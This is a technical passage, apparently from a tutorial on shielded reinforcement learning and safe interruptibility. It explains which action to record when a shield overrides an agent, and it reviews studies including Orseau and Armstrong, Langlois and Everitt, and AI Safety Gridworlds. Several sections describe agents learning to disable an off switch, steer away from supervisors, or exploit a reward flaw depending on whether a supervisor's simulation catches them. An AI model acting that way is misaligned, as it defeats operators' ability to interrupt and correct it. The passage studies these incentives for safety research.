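Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, identified the same problem in robot learning. Their agent has a task policy and a recovery policy, which takes over when a learned safety critic predicts too high a risk. They warn that if the task policy trains on the recovery policy's actions, it may keep making the same unsafe proposals, because nothing connects them to their outcomes. They therefore relabel each tuple with the proposed action. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block without toppling the blocks around it, and it rarely succeeded without the relabelling. The learner was soft actor-critic, so the result is only indirect evidence about Q-learning, but without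 relabelling its critic gets no data on blocked actions, just like a Q-learner trained on executed actions.

Masking the target corrects the value of the ledge, as the last row of the table shows. It takes more computation, though, because the program has to check which actions the shield permits in the next state. The program can reduce this work by checking those actions from highest value to lowest and stopping at the first one the shield permits.

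The masked target also leaves "fast" as the agent's preferred action at B. This is harmless when "slow" is the only alternative, but it can do harm when there are several. Suppose "medium" is available again, the shield's fallback is "slow", and q₀ is 10. The masked target values the ledge at 6.3, which is correct if the agent then goes at medium speed. But the agent takes the ledge and proposes "fast", so the shield makes it go slow and it earns 3.6, less than it would have earned by taking the detour.

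The designer can avoid this by restricting the agent's choice as well as the target. For example, the Q-learner in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* executes the permitted action with the highest value. The value of "fast" then doesn't affect what the agent does, and the system behaves like one with a preemptive shield.

A simpler fix for a Q-table is to start its values low. If rewards are never negative, starting at zero ensures that an untried action never has a higher value than a permitted action whose value the agent has learned. However, the designer can then no longer use high starting values to encourage exploration, and the fix depends on the shield blocking the action from the start of training.

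### Untested actions in a neural network

With a neural network, the estimate for an untested action can rise during training even if it started low. Suppose a network takes a speed as its input and estimates the return. The shield permits speeds up to 2 metres a second, and speeds of 0, 1 and 2 have earned returns of 0, 2 and 4. A network that fits these points with a straight line will predict 10 for a speed of 5. The agent proposes 5, the shield executes 2, and the learner records another return of 4 for a speed of 2. The network already predicts this correctly, so the update changes nothing and the agent keeps proposing 5. A proposed-action tuple would instead record a return of 4 for a speed of 5, and training on it would lower the estimate.

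Researchers have studied this problem mostly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum in the Q-learning target can select an action that the dataset does not contain for the next state. If the network overestimates that action's value, the error enters the target and spreads to the values of earlier states and actions. The untested action "fast" raises the value of the ledge in the same way.

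*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) formally defines the extrapolation error of a state-action pair as the difference between its value in the approximate decision process defined by the replay buffer's data and its value in the real environment. The paper points out that reweighting the stored tuples cannot make up for missing ones. A shielded learner that stores only executed actions has no tuples for forbidden actions, so prioritised replay would not help.

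The error can be large in practice. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares the actions in several datasets with those the trained networks rated highest. The dataset actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the highest-rated actions were almost always at the limit of the allowed range. Layer normalisation, a common technique for stabilising networks, did not prevent this.

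An agent that learns online can usually correct such mistakes, because it tries the actions it overestimates and gets worse results than it expected. If a shield blocks an action, a learner that records only executed actions never gets that result. Longer training adds data only about permitted actions. Recording the proposed action restores the correction, because the agent most often proposes the actions with the most inflated values.

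The shield can also supply data about forbidden actions directly. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests what it calls an informed shield with a deep Q-network that plays Snake against an opponent. Whenever the agent enters a state where the shield blocks some actions, the learner receives a negative reward for each blocked action. These actions therefore get low values even if the agent never proposes them. However, the shield has to identify every blocked action in the state, so this takes as many safety checks as a mask.

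### When the shield changes during training

Shields often change during training. Designers may correct a shield's rules, or the shield may update its risk estimates as the agent gathers experience. The convergence argument for proposed-action tuples then no longer applies, because it assumes that the shield's replacement rule is fixed. Replay buffers make the problem worse because they mix tuples from different versions of the shield.

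Suppose engineers reinforce the ledge and the new shield permits "fast" at B. The best policy is now to take the ledge and go fast, for a return of 9. But the replay buffer still contains proposed-action tuples from the old shield, in which "fast" earned 4. If the learner draws tuples at random from the buffer, its value for "fast" will settle near the average of the old 4s and the new 10s. The new tuples must make up more than about 44% of these before the agent prefers the ledge to the detour. Until then, it takes the detour and reaches B only when it explores, so new tuples come in slowly.

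The opposite change causes a mistake that the agent corrects faster. If the shield used to permit "fast" and now blocks it, the old tuples make the ledge look too valuable. The agent takes the ledge and has to go slow, but each such episode adds a tuple that lowers the value of "fast".

A learner without a replay buffer can have the same problem. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning divides each update by the number of times it has updated that action in that state, which gives old and new outcomes equal weight. After 100 updates towards 4 and 100 towards 10, the value would be 7. A constant step size gradually reduces the weight of old outcomes.

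Executed-action tuples stay valid through both changes as long as the environment stays the same. "Slow" earns 4 and "fast" earns 10 whichever version of the shield was running. The current shield affects the update only through the mask in the target. The learner should recompute this mask at each update, because a mask stored with the tuple also goes out of date.

When the shield becomes stricter, the learner can apply the new mask to its old data and lower the ledge's value to 3.6 without new experience. When the shield becomes more permissive, the old executed-action tuples are still correct but include no data on "fast", so the agent has to try it.

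Without a mask, executed-action tuples can do more harm under a changing shield than under a fixed one. Suppose an inaccurate early shield allows "fast" and the learner correctly records a value of 10. If the shield then improves and blocks "fast", the value stays at 10, however low it started. Goodall and Belardinelli describe agents that get stuck this way, repeatedly proposing unsafe actions that once earned a high reward. They say relabelling the tuples with the proposed action, as in Recovery RL, does not solve the problem.

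The ledge task suggests that they are half right. Suppose the value of "fast" starts at 10, "slow" is at 4 and the step size is 0.1. Each proposed-action update moves the value of "fast" a tenth of the way to 4. After eight overrides it is about 6.6, which brings the ledge's target below the detour's 6, so relabelling corrects the agent's choice at A. But the value of "fast" never falls below 4, so the agent never prefers "slow". With Goodall and Belardinelli's target of zero, the value is below 4 after nine overrides and the agent stops proposing "fast".

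Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the Q-values in their method still converge as the backup policy improves and the shield stabilizes. The proof requires non-negative rewards, suitable step sizes, and a shield that can detect unsafe actions within a limited number of steps. Their experiments compare the method with Recovery RL, but the two systems also estimate risk differently, so the results do not show how much of the difference comes from the tuples.

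Recovery RL updates both its safety critic and its recovery policy after every step, but its replay buffer keeps the tuples relabelled under earlier versions. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not measure how much these old tuples affect learning. They pretrained both components on 20,000 transitions from examples of unsafe behaviour, and found that turning off later updates reduced performance much less than skipping the pretraining. The shield may therefore have changed too little during training for the old tuples to affect learning much.

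The shield's own estimates should always come from executed actions. Goodall and Belardinelli count the outcomes of executed actions to estimate transition probabilities, and Thananjeyan and colleagues train the safety critic on a separate buffer of executed actions. If the shield instead learned from proposed-action tuples, "fast" at B would appear to lead to the same harmless outcome as "slow". The shield could then estimate that "fast" is safe and start to permit it.

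### Logging both actions

A designer who wants to keep the choice of learning tuple open can log the state, the proposed action, the executed action, the reward, the next state and a flag that marks overrides. These fields are enough to build any of the four options and to add a penalty later, provided the logged reward is the original one. The log stores one extra action and one extra bit per step.

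A flag set by the shield records whether it intervened, so the program does not have to infer this by comparing the proposed and executed actions. With continuous actions, that comparison would need a threshold, because rounding or a motor's limits can make the two differ slightly even when the shield has not intervened.

If the shield may change, the log should also identify the version that was running. The program can then check each stored proposal against the current shield and decide which tuples to keep:

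| Old shield | Current shield | Proposed-action tuple | Executed-action tuple |
|---|---|---|---|
| permitted the proposal | permits it | keep | keep |
| permitted the proposal | rejects it | discard | keep |
| rejected the proposal | rejects it | keep if the replacement rule is the same | keep |
| rejected the proposal | permits it | discard | keep |

In the second row, the log records the outcome of executing the proposed action, but the agent would now get the outcome of a replacement. In the fourth row, the log records only the replacement's outcome. The executed-action tuples remain usable in every row, as long as the target uses the current mask.

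Logging both proposed and executed actions also helps a designer find mistakes. A learner trained only on executed actions can have a low prediction error while the shield overrides the same proposal thousands of times, and the executed actions alone would look like a well-behaved agent's. With both logged, the designer can count overrides by state and compare the agent's value for each rejected proposal with the return that followed. In the ledge task with a starting value of 10, the log would show that the agent values "fast" at 10 but earns 4 every time it proposes that action.

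## Safe interruptibility: when Q-learning and SARSA ignore overrides

A Q-learner that trains on executed actions learns the values of the unshielded environment, provided the environment executes every action often enough. Its policy then does not account for the overrides. This can greatly reduce reward when the shield is permanent, but safe interruptibility requires it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced safe interruptibility with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The designer still wants it to fetch boxes and did not intend the shutdowns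 to change the task. In other settings, an agent might learn to disable its off switch.

### Interruptions as changes to the agent's policy

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in the environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(s) gives the probability that state s calls for an interruption, for example because a robot is close to a cliff or an operator has pressed a button.
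- The interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions during an interruption.
- The sequence θ_t, between 0 and 1, limits how often interruptions take effect at time t.

The executed action then follows the distribution

INT(π)(a | s) = θ_t I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a | s)

where π is the base policy, which the agent follows when nobody interrupts it. In the ledge task, I would be 1 at B and 0 at A, and π_INT would always go slow.

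θ is there to let some interruptions fail. If it were always 1, the agent would never go fast at B and could not learn what that action is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start with a lower θ and require it to rise to 1 in the limit. They stress that θ is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not how often someone presses it.

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and interruption policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 makes the base policy optimal in the limit for the environment without interruptions. From each situation the interrupted agent actually reaches, the definition compares the return the base policy would earn with no further interruptions to the best possible return. The strong version requires the gap between these returns to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average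 over time. Interruptions may therefore still affect what the agent does early in training.

### Q-learning, SARSA and Safe SARSA

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets the strong version in a finite MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other. Rewards must be bounded and step sizes must shrink at the usual rate. The agent's exploration also has to fade out, yet the interrupted agent must still execute every action in every state infinitely often. One pair of schedules that achieves both is

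ε = c / √n and θ = 1 − c′ / √n

where ε is the exploration rate, n is the number of visits to the state, and c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. Consider an action that the agent takes only when it explores and the interruption fails. If there are m actions, its probability on the nth visit is cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n has no upper limit, so the agent will try the action infinitely often.

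But that sum grows very slowly. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, the expected number of tries is about five after 10,000 visits and seven after a million. By the 10,000th visit, 99% of interruptions take effect.

Once exploration is guaranteed, Q-learning's values converge to the optimal ones for the uninterrupted environment, because its update does not depend on whether the agent or the interruption policy chose the executed action.

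SARSA's target instead contains the next action the agent actually takes, which may come from the interruption policy. Orseau and Armstrong give a counterexample with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can earn another 1, but an interruption there forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always taking the action worth 1 gives a return of 2. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, that return falls to 1.75 or less, while staying in the first state gives 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. SARSA therefore learns to stay in the first state, where it can't be interrupted, and its policy's return remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum however long it trains.

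Safe SARSA fixes this by changing where the next action comes from:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

The action a is still the executed one, but a′ is now sampled from the base policy, whether or not the agent then takes it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe SARSA converges to the same values as SARSA without interruptions, under the same exploration conditions as Q-learning. They also prove the weak version for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any computable deterministic environment, although no computer could run it. They leave open whether every algorithm has such a fix, and say the answer is unclear for methods that search directly for a policy.

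### Overrides that depend on the policy

The initiation function depends on the agent's situation but not on the action the agent proposes. This is enough to describe the shield at B, because "slow" is the only permitted action there and replacing "slow" with "slow" changes nothing. If "medium" were also permitted, an interruption scheme would replace it as often as "fast", whereas a shield would not replace it.

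Langlois and Everitt cover both cases with the modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with an additional function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment executes a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. Suppose a shield catches each rejected proposal with probability q and replaces b with a with probability ρ(a | s, b). Then

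P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) + q Σ_b π(b | s) ρ(a | s, b) if the shield permits a, and (1 − q) π(a | s) otherwise

where the sum runs over the rejected actions b. P_A can also depend on what the agent would do in other states, or even on the inside of a policy network. For example, a supervisor might let an agent proceed only after inspecting the network's hidden activations.

In an ordinary MDP, several learning objectives lead to the same optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can lead to different policies once something modifies the actions:

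| Objective | How it values the next state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | the highest action value | Q-learning |
| Virtual policy value | the average over actions the policy would choose | Virtual SARSA |
| Empirical policy value | the average over actions the environment would execute | Empirical SARSA |
| Reward maximisation | not at all; it compares whole policies by total reward | evolution strategies |

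In the first three, Q(s, a) is the value of executing a, and the agent proposes the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear in the first two, so their solution is the optimal policy for the environment without overrides. Virtual SARSA extends Safe SARSA to any form of override. Empirical SARSA is ordinary SARSA trained on executed actions.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Virtual SARSA converges to the same values as Q-learning if the environment executes every action in every state infinitely often and exploration decreases to zero. Under the same conditions, Empirical SARSA converges to the solution of its own objective, if a solution exists.

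Their example without a solution has one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 earns 1 and returns the agent to the same state. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. If the agent always chooses action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to action 3. If it always chooses action 3, the supervisor substitutes action 2 next time and action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back. If it mixes the two, action 3 is worth more than 2, so a greedy policy would always choose action 3.

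Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways a policy can adapt to overrides. With an adversarial state incentive, the agent steers towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for example by hiding from a supervisor. With an adversarial policy incentive, it changes its proposals so that they don't trigger an override. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA have neither incentive, Empirical SARSA has only the state incentive, and reward maximisation has both.

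### The ledge task with an imperfect shield

Suppose the shield at B catches "fast" 99% of the time and lets it through the other 1% of the time. Proposing "fast" then earns 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 10 = 4.06 on average, so taking the ledge and proposing "fast" returns 0.9 × 4.06 = 3.654. The table shows what each learner converges to after exploration fades out.

| Learner | Action whose value changes | Next action in the target | "fast" | "slow" | Ledge | Choice at A |
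|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | executed | highest value | 10 | 4 | 9 | ledge |
| Virtual SARSA | executed | drawn from the policy | 10 | 4 | 9 | ledge |
| Empirical SARSA | executed | executed | 10 | 4 | 3.654 | detour |
| Q-learning | proposed | highest value | 4.06 | 4 | 3.654 | detour |
| SARSA | proposed | proposed | 4.06 | 4 | 3.654 | detour |

The first two learners take the ledge and earn 3.654 on average, although the detour would earn them 6. They are nevertheless safely interruptible. If the designer switched off the shield, they would immediately earn 9, while the other three would keep taking the detour.

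The two rows for Q-learning differ only in the recorded action. The theorems of Orseau and Armstrong and of Langlois and Everitt assume that the learner observes the executed action. If the tuple records the proposed action instead, the overrides become part of the environment's dynamics, and Q-learning adapts to them. It is easy to record the wrong action in practice, because a wrapper like the one Hunt and colleagues use returns only the reward and the next state. A Q-learner behind such a wrapper trains on its proposed actions and is not safely interruptible.

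All five learners would still propose "fast" if they reached B. The margin is 6 when training on executed actions but only 0.06 when training on proposed actions, so in the latter case a small penalty for overrides would reverse the preference.

If a permitted action "medium", worth 7, is added, the adaptive learners behave differently. The Q-learner trained on proposals now proposes "medium" at B, values the ledge at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and takes the ledge. Empirical SARSA still values "fast" at 10 and would propose it at B, where the shield would nearly always make the agent go slow. It therefore still values the ledge at 3.654 and takes the detour, earning 6 instead of 6.3. Empirical SARSA has the state incentive without the policy incentive, since it avoids B but does not change its proposal there.

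A SARSA program can also mix proposed and executed actions. If it updates the value of the proposed action but uses the executed next action in the target, it counts the override twice. Suppose the original shield, without "medium", overrides "fast" only half the time. Proposing "fast" is then worth 7 and the ledge is worth 6.3, so the agent should take the ledge. This learner instead values the ledge at 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7) = 4.95 and takes the detour.

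### Tests in small environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two environments that test opposite responses to overrides. In Off-Switch, the agent loses 1 per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. On its way to the goal, it passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can prevent this by pressing a button, but reaching the button takes extra steps. Pressing the button earns more on average, but a safely interruptible agent should not press it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the same task among its environments.

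In Whisky-Gold, the agent should learn to avoid the override. It earns 50 for reaching the gold and an extra 5 for drinking whisky on the way. After it drinks the whisky, 90% of its actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold.

Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In Off-Switch, A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, did not. Rainbow's result depended on training it on the action that replaced its own during an interruption. If the interruption changed "left" to "up", Rainbow had to train on "up", which required a change to the code.

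In Whisky-Gold, Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the position afterward as if it could still walk straight to the gold. A version with SARSA's update avoided the whisky. Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to Rainbow being off-policy, which means it learns the best policy as if the agent could follow it, while SARSA is on-policy and learns to cope with the agent's own deviations.

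Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation. They argue that virtual SARSA is on-policy but converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they adapt to overrides in different ways. How an algorithm responds to overrides depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit.

The ledge task gives a second reason to doubt that being off-policy explains why an algorithm ignores overrides. Q-learning is off-policy whether it records the proposed or the executed action, yet it ignores overrides only if it records the executed one. This reason holds even if one counts Virtual SARSA as off-policy because it evaluates the virtual policy using data from the empirical one.

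Q-learning can also lose its safe interruptibility when it uses multi-step returns, which designers usually choose for learning speed. Leike and colleagues used one-step updates because Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its targets covered three steps. A multi-step target adds up several observed rewards before it uses an estimated value, so later overrides affect it directly. In the ledge task, a two-step target for the ledge is 0.9 times whatever the agent earns at B. If the agent proposes "fast" at B, this target averages 3.654 even if every tuple contains the executed action.

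Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with tables of values instead of neural networks. They shrank the Whisky-Gold grid and made the random actions tend away from the gold. They also added an environment of their own, Simulation-Oversight, in which the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort:

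| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

The environment sends the agent to the opposite setting 10% of the time. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and forces it to abort if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. The simulation includes the agent's random exploration, so about 7% of the time the supervisor sees some other action and does not intervene. This lets the agent learn the value of exploiting the flaw in reality.

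The results were:

| Learner | Simulation-Oversight | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | chooses reality and exploits | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | chooses reality and exploits | no | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | chooses simulation and exploits | yes | no |

Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward, took the overrides into account in all three environments.

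For each algorithm, all 100 training runs in Simulation-Oversight ended with the same policy. Based on the rewards above, Q-learning and Virtual SARSA earn about −2.6 per episode, and Empirical SARSA earns about 0.6. Choosing reality and completing the task would earn 1.8. All three algorithms started with that better policy because of how the program broke ties, but they learned worse policies during training.

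For the other two environments, Langlois and Everitt report 15 runs per agent in their figures but 10 in their appendix. They say that all runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour. However, the share of Virtual SARSA runs that disabled the off switch rose again late in training. They attribute this rise to a fixed step size, having seen individual runs switch back and forth. The Virtual SARSA result for the off switch is therefore the least certain entry in the table.

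Each algorithm behaves as intended in only one of the two gridworlds. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can make either algorithm work in both by choosing which overrides to show the learner. If the recorded action were the one chosen before the whisky altered it, the whisky's effect would become part of the environment's dynamics, and Q-learning would avoid the whisky.

A robot could face both kinds of override at once if a supervisor sometimes replaced its proposed action and a worn motor sometimes distorted the resulting command. If the tuple contains the command sent to the motor, Q-learning ignores the supervisor and learns to compensate for the motor's distortion. This requires each override to depend only on the current state and action. In Simulation-Oversight, the outcome of a proposed action in reality also depends on what the agent would do in simulation, so the supervisor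 would not be a fixed part of the environment whichever action the tuple contained.

### When the conditions fail

If the shield never fails, the environment never executes "fast" at B and the theorems no longer apply. The value of "fast" then stays at its starting value q₀ for all three learners that train on executed actions:

| Learner | Ledge value, 99% of overrides succeed | Ledge value, all succeed |
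|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual SARSA, executed actions | 9 | 0.9 × the larger of q₀ and 4 |
| Empirical SARSA | 3.654 | 3.6 |
| Q-learning, proposed actions | 3.654 | 3.6 |

Q-learning on executed actions therefore appears to have adapted to the shield if q₀ is zero and to ignore it if q₀ is 10, but it has learned nothing about going fast in either case.

With an almost perfect shield, Q-learning on executed actions can behave just like an adaptive learner until the environment first executes "fast", which can take a long time. Suppose values start at zero, 99% of overrides succeed and the agent always explores 10% of the time. Once the agent prefers the detour and "slow", it takes the ledge in 5% of episodes, proposes "fast" on 5% of those visits, and gets past the shield on 1% of those attempts. The environment would then execute "fast" about once in 40,000 episodes.

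Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to let interruptions fail less and less often, but each time one fails, the agent executes an action that the operator wanted to stop. This may be acceptable for a robot that gets wet in the rain, but not for one at the edge of a cliff. Q-learning could instead get the missing experience from a simulator or from logs of another controller, since it can learn from actions regardless of who chose them. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a different use of simulation, in which the agent is moved into a simulation when someone presses the button, so that from its point of view the episode continues.

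The theorems also assume that an interruption replaces the agent's actions and lets the episode continue. Möhn instead ended the episode whenever a simulated cart balancing a pole moved more than 1 unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position shifted from −0.07 to −0.16 under Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 under a version of SARSA. The results varied between runs, and Möhn draws no firm conclusion. A shift under Q-learning would not contradict the theorem, because ending an episode changes the transition that the learner records. Storing the executed action would not remove the effect.

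### When a designer wants the agent to adapt

Suppose that, in the ledge task, the shield runs in a fraction p of episodes after training and overrides "fast" 99% of the time when it runs. An agent that ignores overrides earns 3.654p + 9(1 − p) on average. An agent that has adapted to them takes the detour and earns 6. Ignoring overrides earns more if p is below about 56%.

Langlois and Everitt give the example of a temporary override in which a supervisor stops an autonomous car from leaving the road during training but will not be there in deployment. The car should not learn to rely on those interventions. Ignoring overrides is also useful when the agent could interfere with the override mechanism, as in Off-Switch, because its learned policy has no incentive to interfere. They see a further advantage in Simulation-Oversight, where Q-learning and Virtual SARSA received the least reward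 but kept attempting the exploit in view of the supervisor, which exposed the flaw in the reward.

Adaptation is desirable when a shield is permanent and the agent cannot tamper with it. It is also desirable when the agent's own hardware can be damaged, because the agent should learn to avoid or allow for the damage. Orseau and Armstrong mention planned interruptions as another case. A robot switched off at 2 a.m. every night should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand. They think this may need a completely different solution.

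Safe interruptibility makes an agent indifferent to overrides, but the agent can still choose unsafe actions if its reward is incomplete. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the task's reward correctly and that interruptions are external to the task. Designers often add shields because the reward leaves something out, as in the ledge task, where it omits the risk of damage. A safely interruptible agent would keep proposing "fast" there, and would cause that damage once the designer removed the shield.

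*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and usually treats the training process as part of the system. Raising the shield's success rate from 0 to 99% changes the effect of a proposal at B, but does not change the policy that executed-action Q-learning converges to. By this definition, the system responds as an agent to changes in the environment but not to changes in the shield.

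### Other agents, faulty perception and memory

When several agents learn together, recording one's own executed action is not enough for safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often takes over to brake, but is afraid to do so when the other car is close behind. Because braking slows both cars, the rear car learns to follow too closely, even though nobody ever interrupts it. The front passenger can then no longer brake safely, even on a snowy road.

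The original definition relies on an optimal policy, but in a group, each agent's optimal policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility in terms of individual updates. Given the state, the actions and the current values, the distribution of the next values must not depend on how often interruptions take effect. The agents must also keep trying every action in every state.

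Q-learning meets this requirement if each agent records the executed actions of all agents, but not if each records only its own. Suppose two agents earn 1 when they take the same action and 0 otherwise, and interruptions push the second agent towards action 1. The first agent's average reward for action 0 then depends on how often someone interrupts the second, so those interruptions still affect what the first agent learns.

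El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners can fix this by discarding every step on which anyone was interrupted, if they receive a signal when it happens. In the single-agent ledge task, discarding overridden steps would also leave a Q-learner with values of 10 for "fast" and 4 for "slow", so it would ignore the shield. But discarding can bias the data if an interruption depends on what the action led to. If an operator marks a step as interrupted only after seeing a bad outcome, the learner never finds out that the outcome can occur. El Mhamdi and colleagues also expect that a learner using neural networks might overfit to the states that interruptions push it into.

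Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, question two other assumptions: that the agent perceives its state correctly, and that an operator can interrupt it in any state. In their example, an attacker makes one state look like another, and the operator cannot interrupt the agent in its true state. The best action in the perceived state brings a penalty of 30 in the true state, and an agent that always takes its highest-valued action gets stuck there. They suggest that agents should never stop exploring entirely, but should rule out actions that are too dangerous. The agent gives up some reward for a chance to escape, and its continued exploration departs from the requirement that exploration fade out.

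Overrides can also affect a policy that has finished learning. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies have a memory of past observations. They found that collisions became more likely after an override ended, because the memory had kept updating on a flight path the policy did not choose. Their best design, which gives the network information about the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74% compared with a standard recurrent policy. The convergence theorems do not address this problem, because they concern what an agent learns from interruptions when it can observe the full state.

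## Policy-gradient learners: which action's probability to update

For a Q-learner, how often an action occurs in the data affects how fast the estimate of its value improves, but not where the estimate ends up. A policy-gradient update adds up terms of the form A ∇ log π(a | s), where the advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The sum is correct only if each action occurs as often as the current policy would choose it. The reason is a short identity:

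Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = 0

A policy's action probabilities sum to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. If every action leads to the same outcome, the updates cancel and the policy does not change on average. When a shield substitutes actions, updates based on the executed actions no longer cancel.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) gives the rule that an on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, while an off-policy algorithm can store either the proposed or the executed action.

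### A policy with two actions

Suppose a policy proposes "safe" with probability 0.2 and "unsafe" with probability 0.8, and the shield executes "safe" in both cases. Every step then earns the same return, R. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of "safe", log(0.2/0.8). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is 0.8 for "safe" and −0.2 for "unsafe". Without a baseline, the expected updates are:

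- Proposed action: 0.2 × 0.8R + 0.8 × (−0.2)R = 0
- Executed action: 1 × 0.8R = 0.8R

The expected update should be zero because both proposals earn the same reward. With the executed-action update, the direction depends on the sign of R. If R is 4, the policy moves towards "safe" and the number of overrides falls, which can look like a benefit of recording the executed action. If R is −4, the policy moves towards "unsafe". Adding 8 to every reward would reverse that movement, even though the two proposals would still earn the same reward.

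The proposed-action update averages zero, but a single step moves the log-odds in proportion to 0.8R or −0.2R, with a standard deviation of 0.4 times the size of R. The policy can therefore drift towards "unsafe" by chance, so a run that ends with many overrides does not show that the program recorded the wrong action.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) treats the lack of a consistent push as a weakness of hard shields. The paper explains that once the shield has switched to a fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next override. This is true in the two-action example, but a policy can still learn to avoid overrides if some permitted action earns more than the fallback.

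### Why a baseline is not enough

Subtracting a baseline b turns the executed-action update into 0.8(R − b). If b equals R exactly, the bias disappears.

In practice the baseline is a learned estimate, and its error replaces R in the policy update. Suppose R is −1, the policy's step size is 0.1, and the baseline starts at zero and closes a tenth of its remaining error after each step. The probability of "safe" falls from 0.2 to about 0.1 before the baseline converges to R, and no later update raises it again. A neural network baseline may never become exact, and it has to keep adjusting as the policy changes.

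Even an exact baseline works here only because the shield always executes the same action. In the version of the ledge task with a third action at B, "slow" earns 4, "medium" earns 7 and the shield replaces "fast" with "slow". Suppose the policy proposes the three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average return at B is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6, so the exact advantages are −0.6 for executing "slow" and 2.4 for executing "medium". If the policy has one score per action, the expected updates to the scores are:

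| Action in the update | "slow" | "medium" | "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.36 |
| Executed | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

The policy proposes "fast" three times as often as "slow", and both lead to the same poor outcome. The proposed-action update therefore lowers the score of "fast" three times as much as that of "slow". The executed-action update lowers only the score of "slow". It still raises the score of "medium", but only by 0.48 relative to "fast", compared with 0.84 under the proposed-action update, so the overrides take longer to stop.

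### What importance weighting can and cannot correct

The usual way to use data from another policy is importance weighting, which multiplies each term by π(a | s) / μ(a | s), where μ is the distribution that produced the actions. In the two-action example, μ gives "safe" a probability of 1, so the weight is 0.2 and the expected update is 0.2 × 0.8R = 0.16R. The bias is smaller than the unweighted 0.8R but has the same sign.

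The remaining bias comes from the action the shield never executes. Importance weighting estimates the gradient for the unshielded environment, which is

0.2 × 0.8 R_safe + 0.8 × (−0.2) R_unsafe = 0.16 (R_safe − R_unsafe)

The data contain no outcomes for "unsafe", so the estimate omits the second term, as if R_unsafe were zero. Reweighting cannot correct this, because there are no "unsafe" samples to weight.

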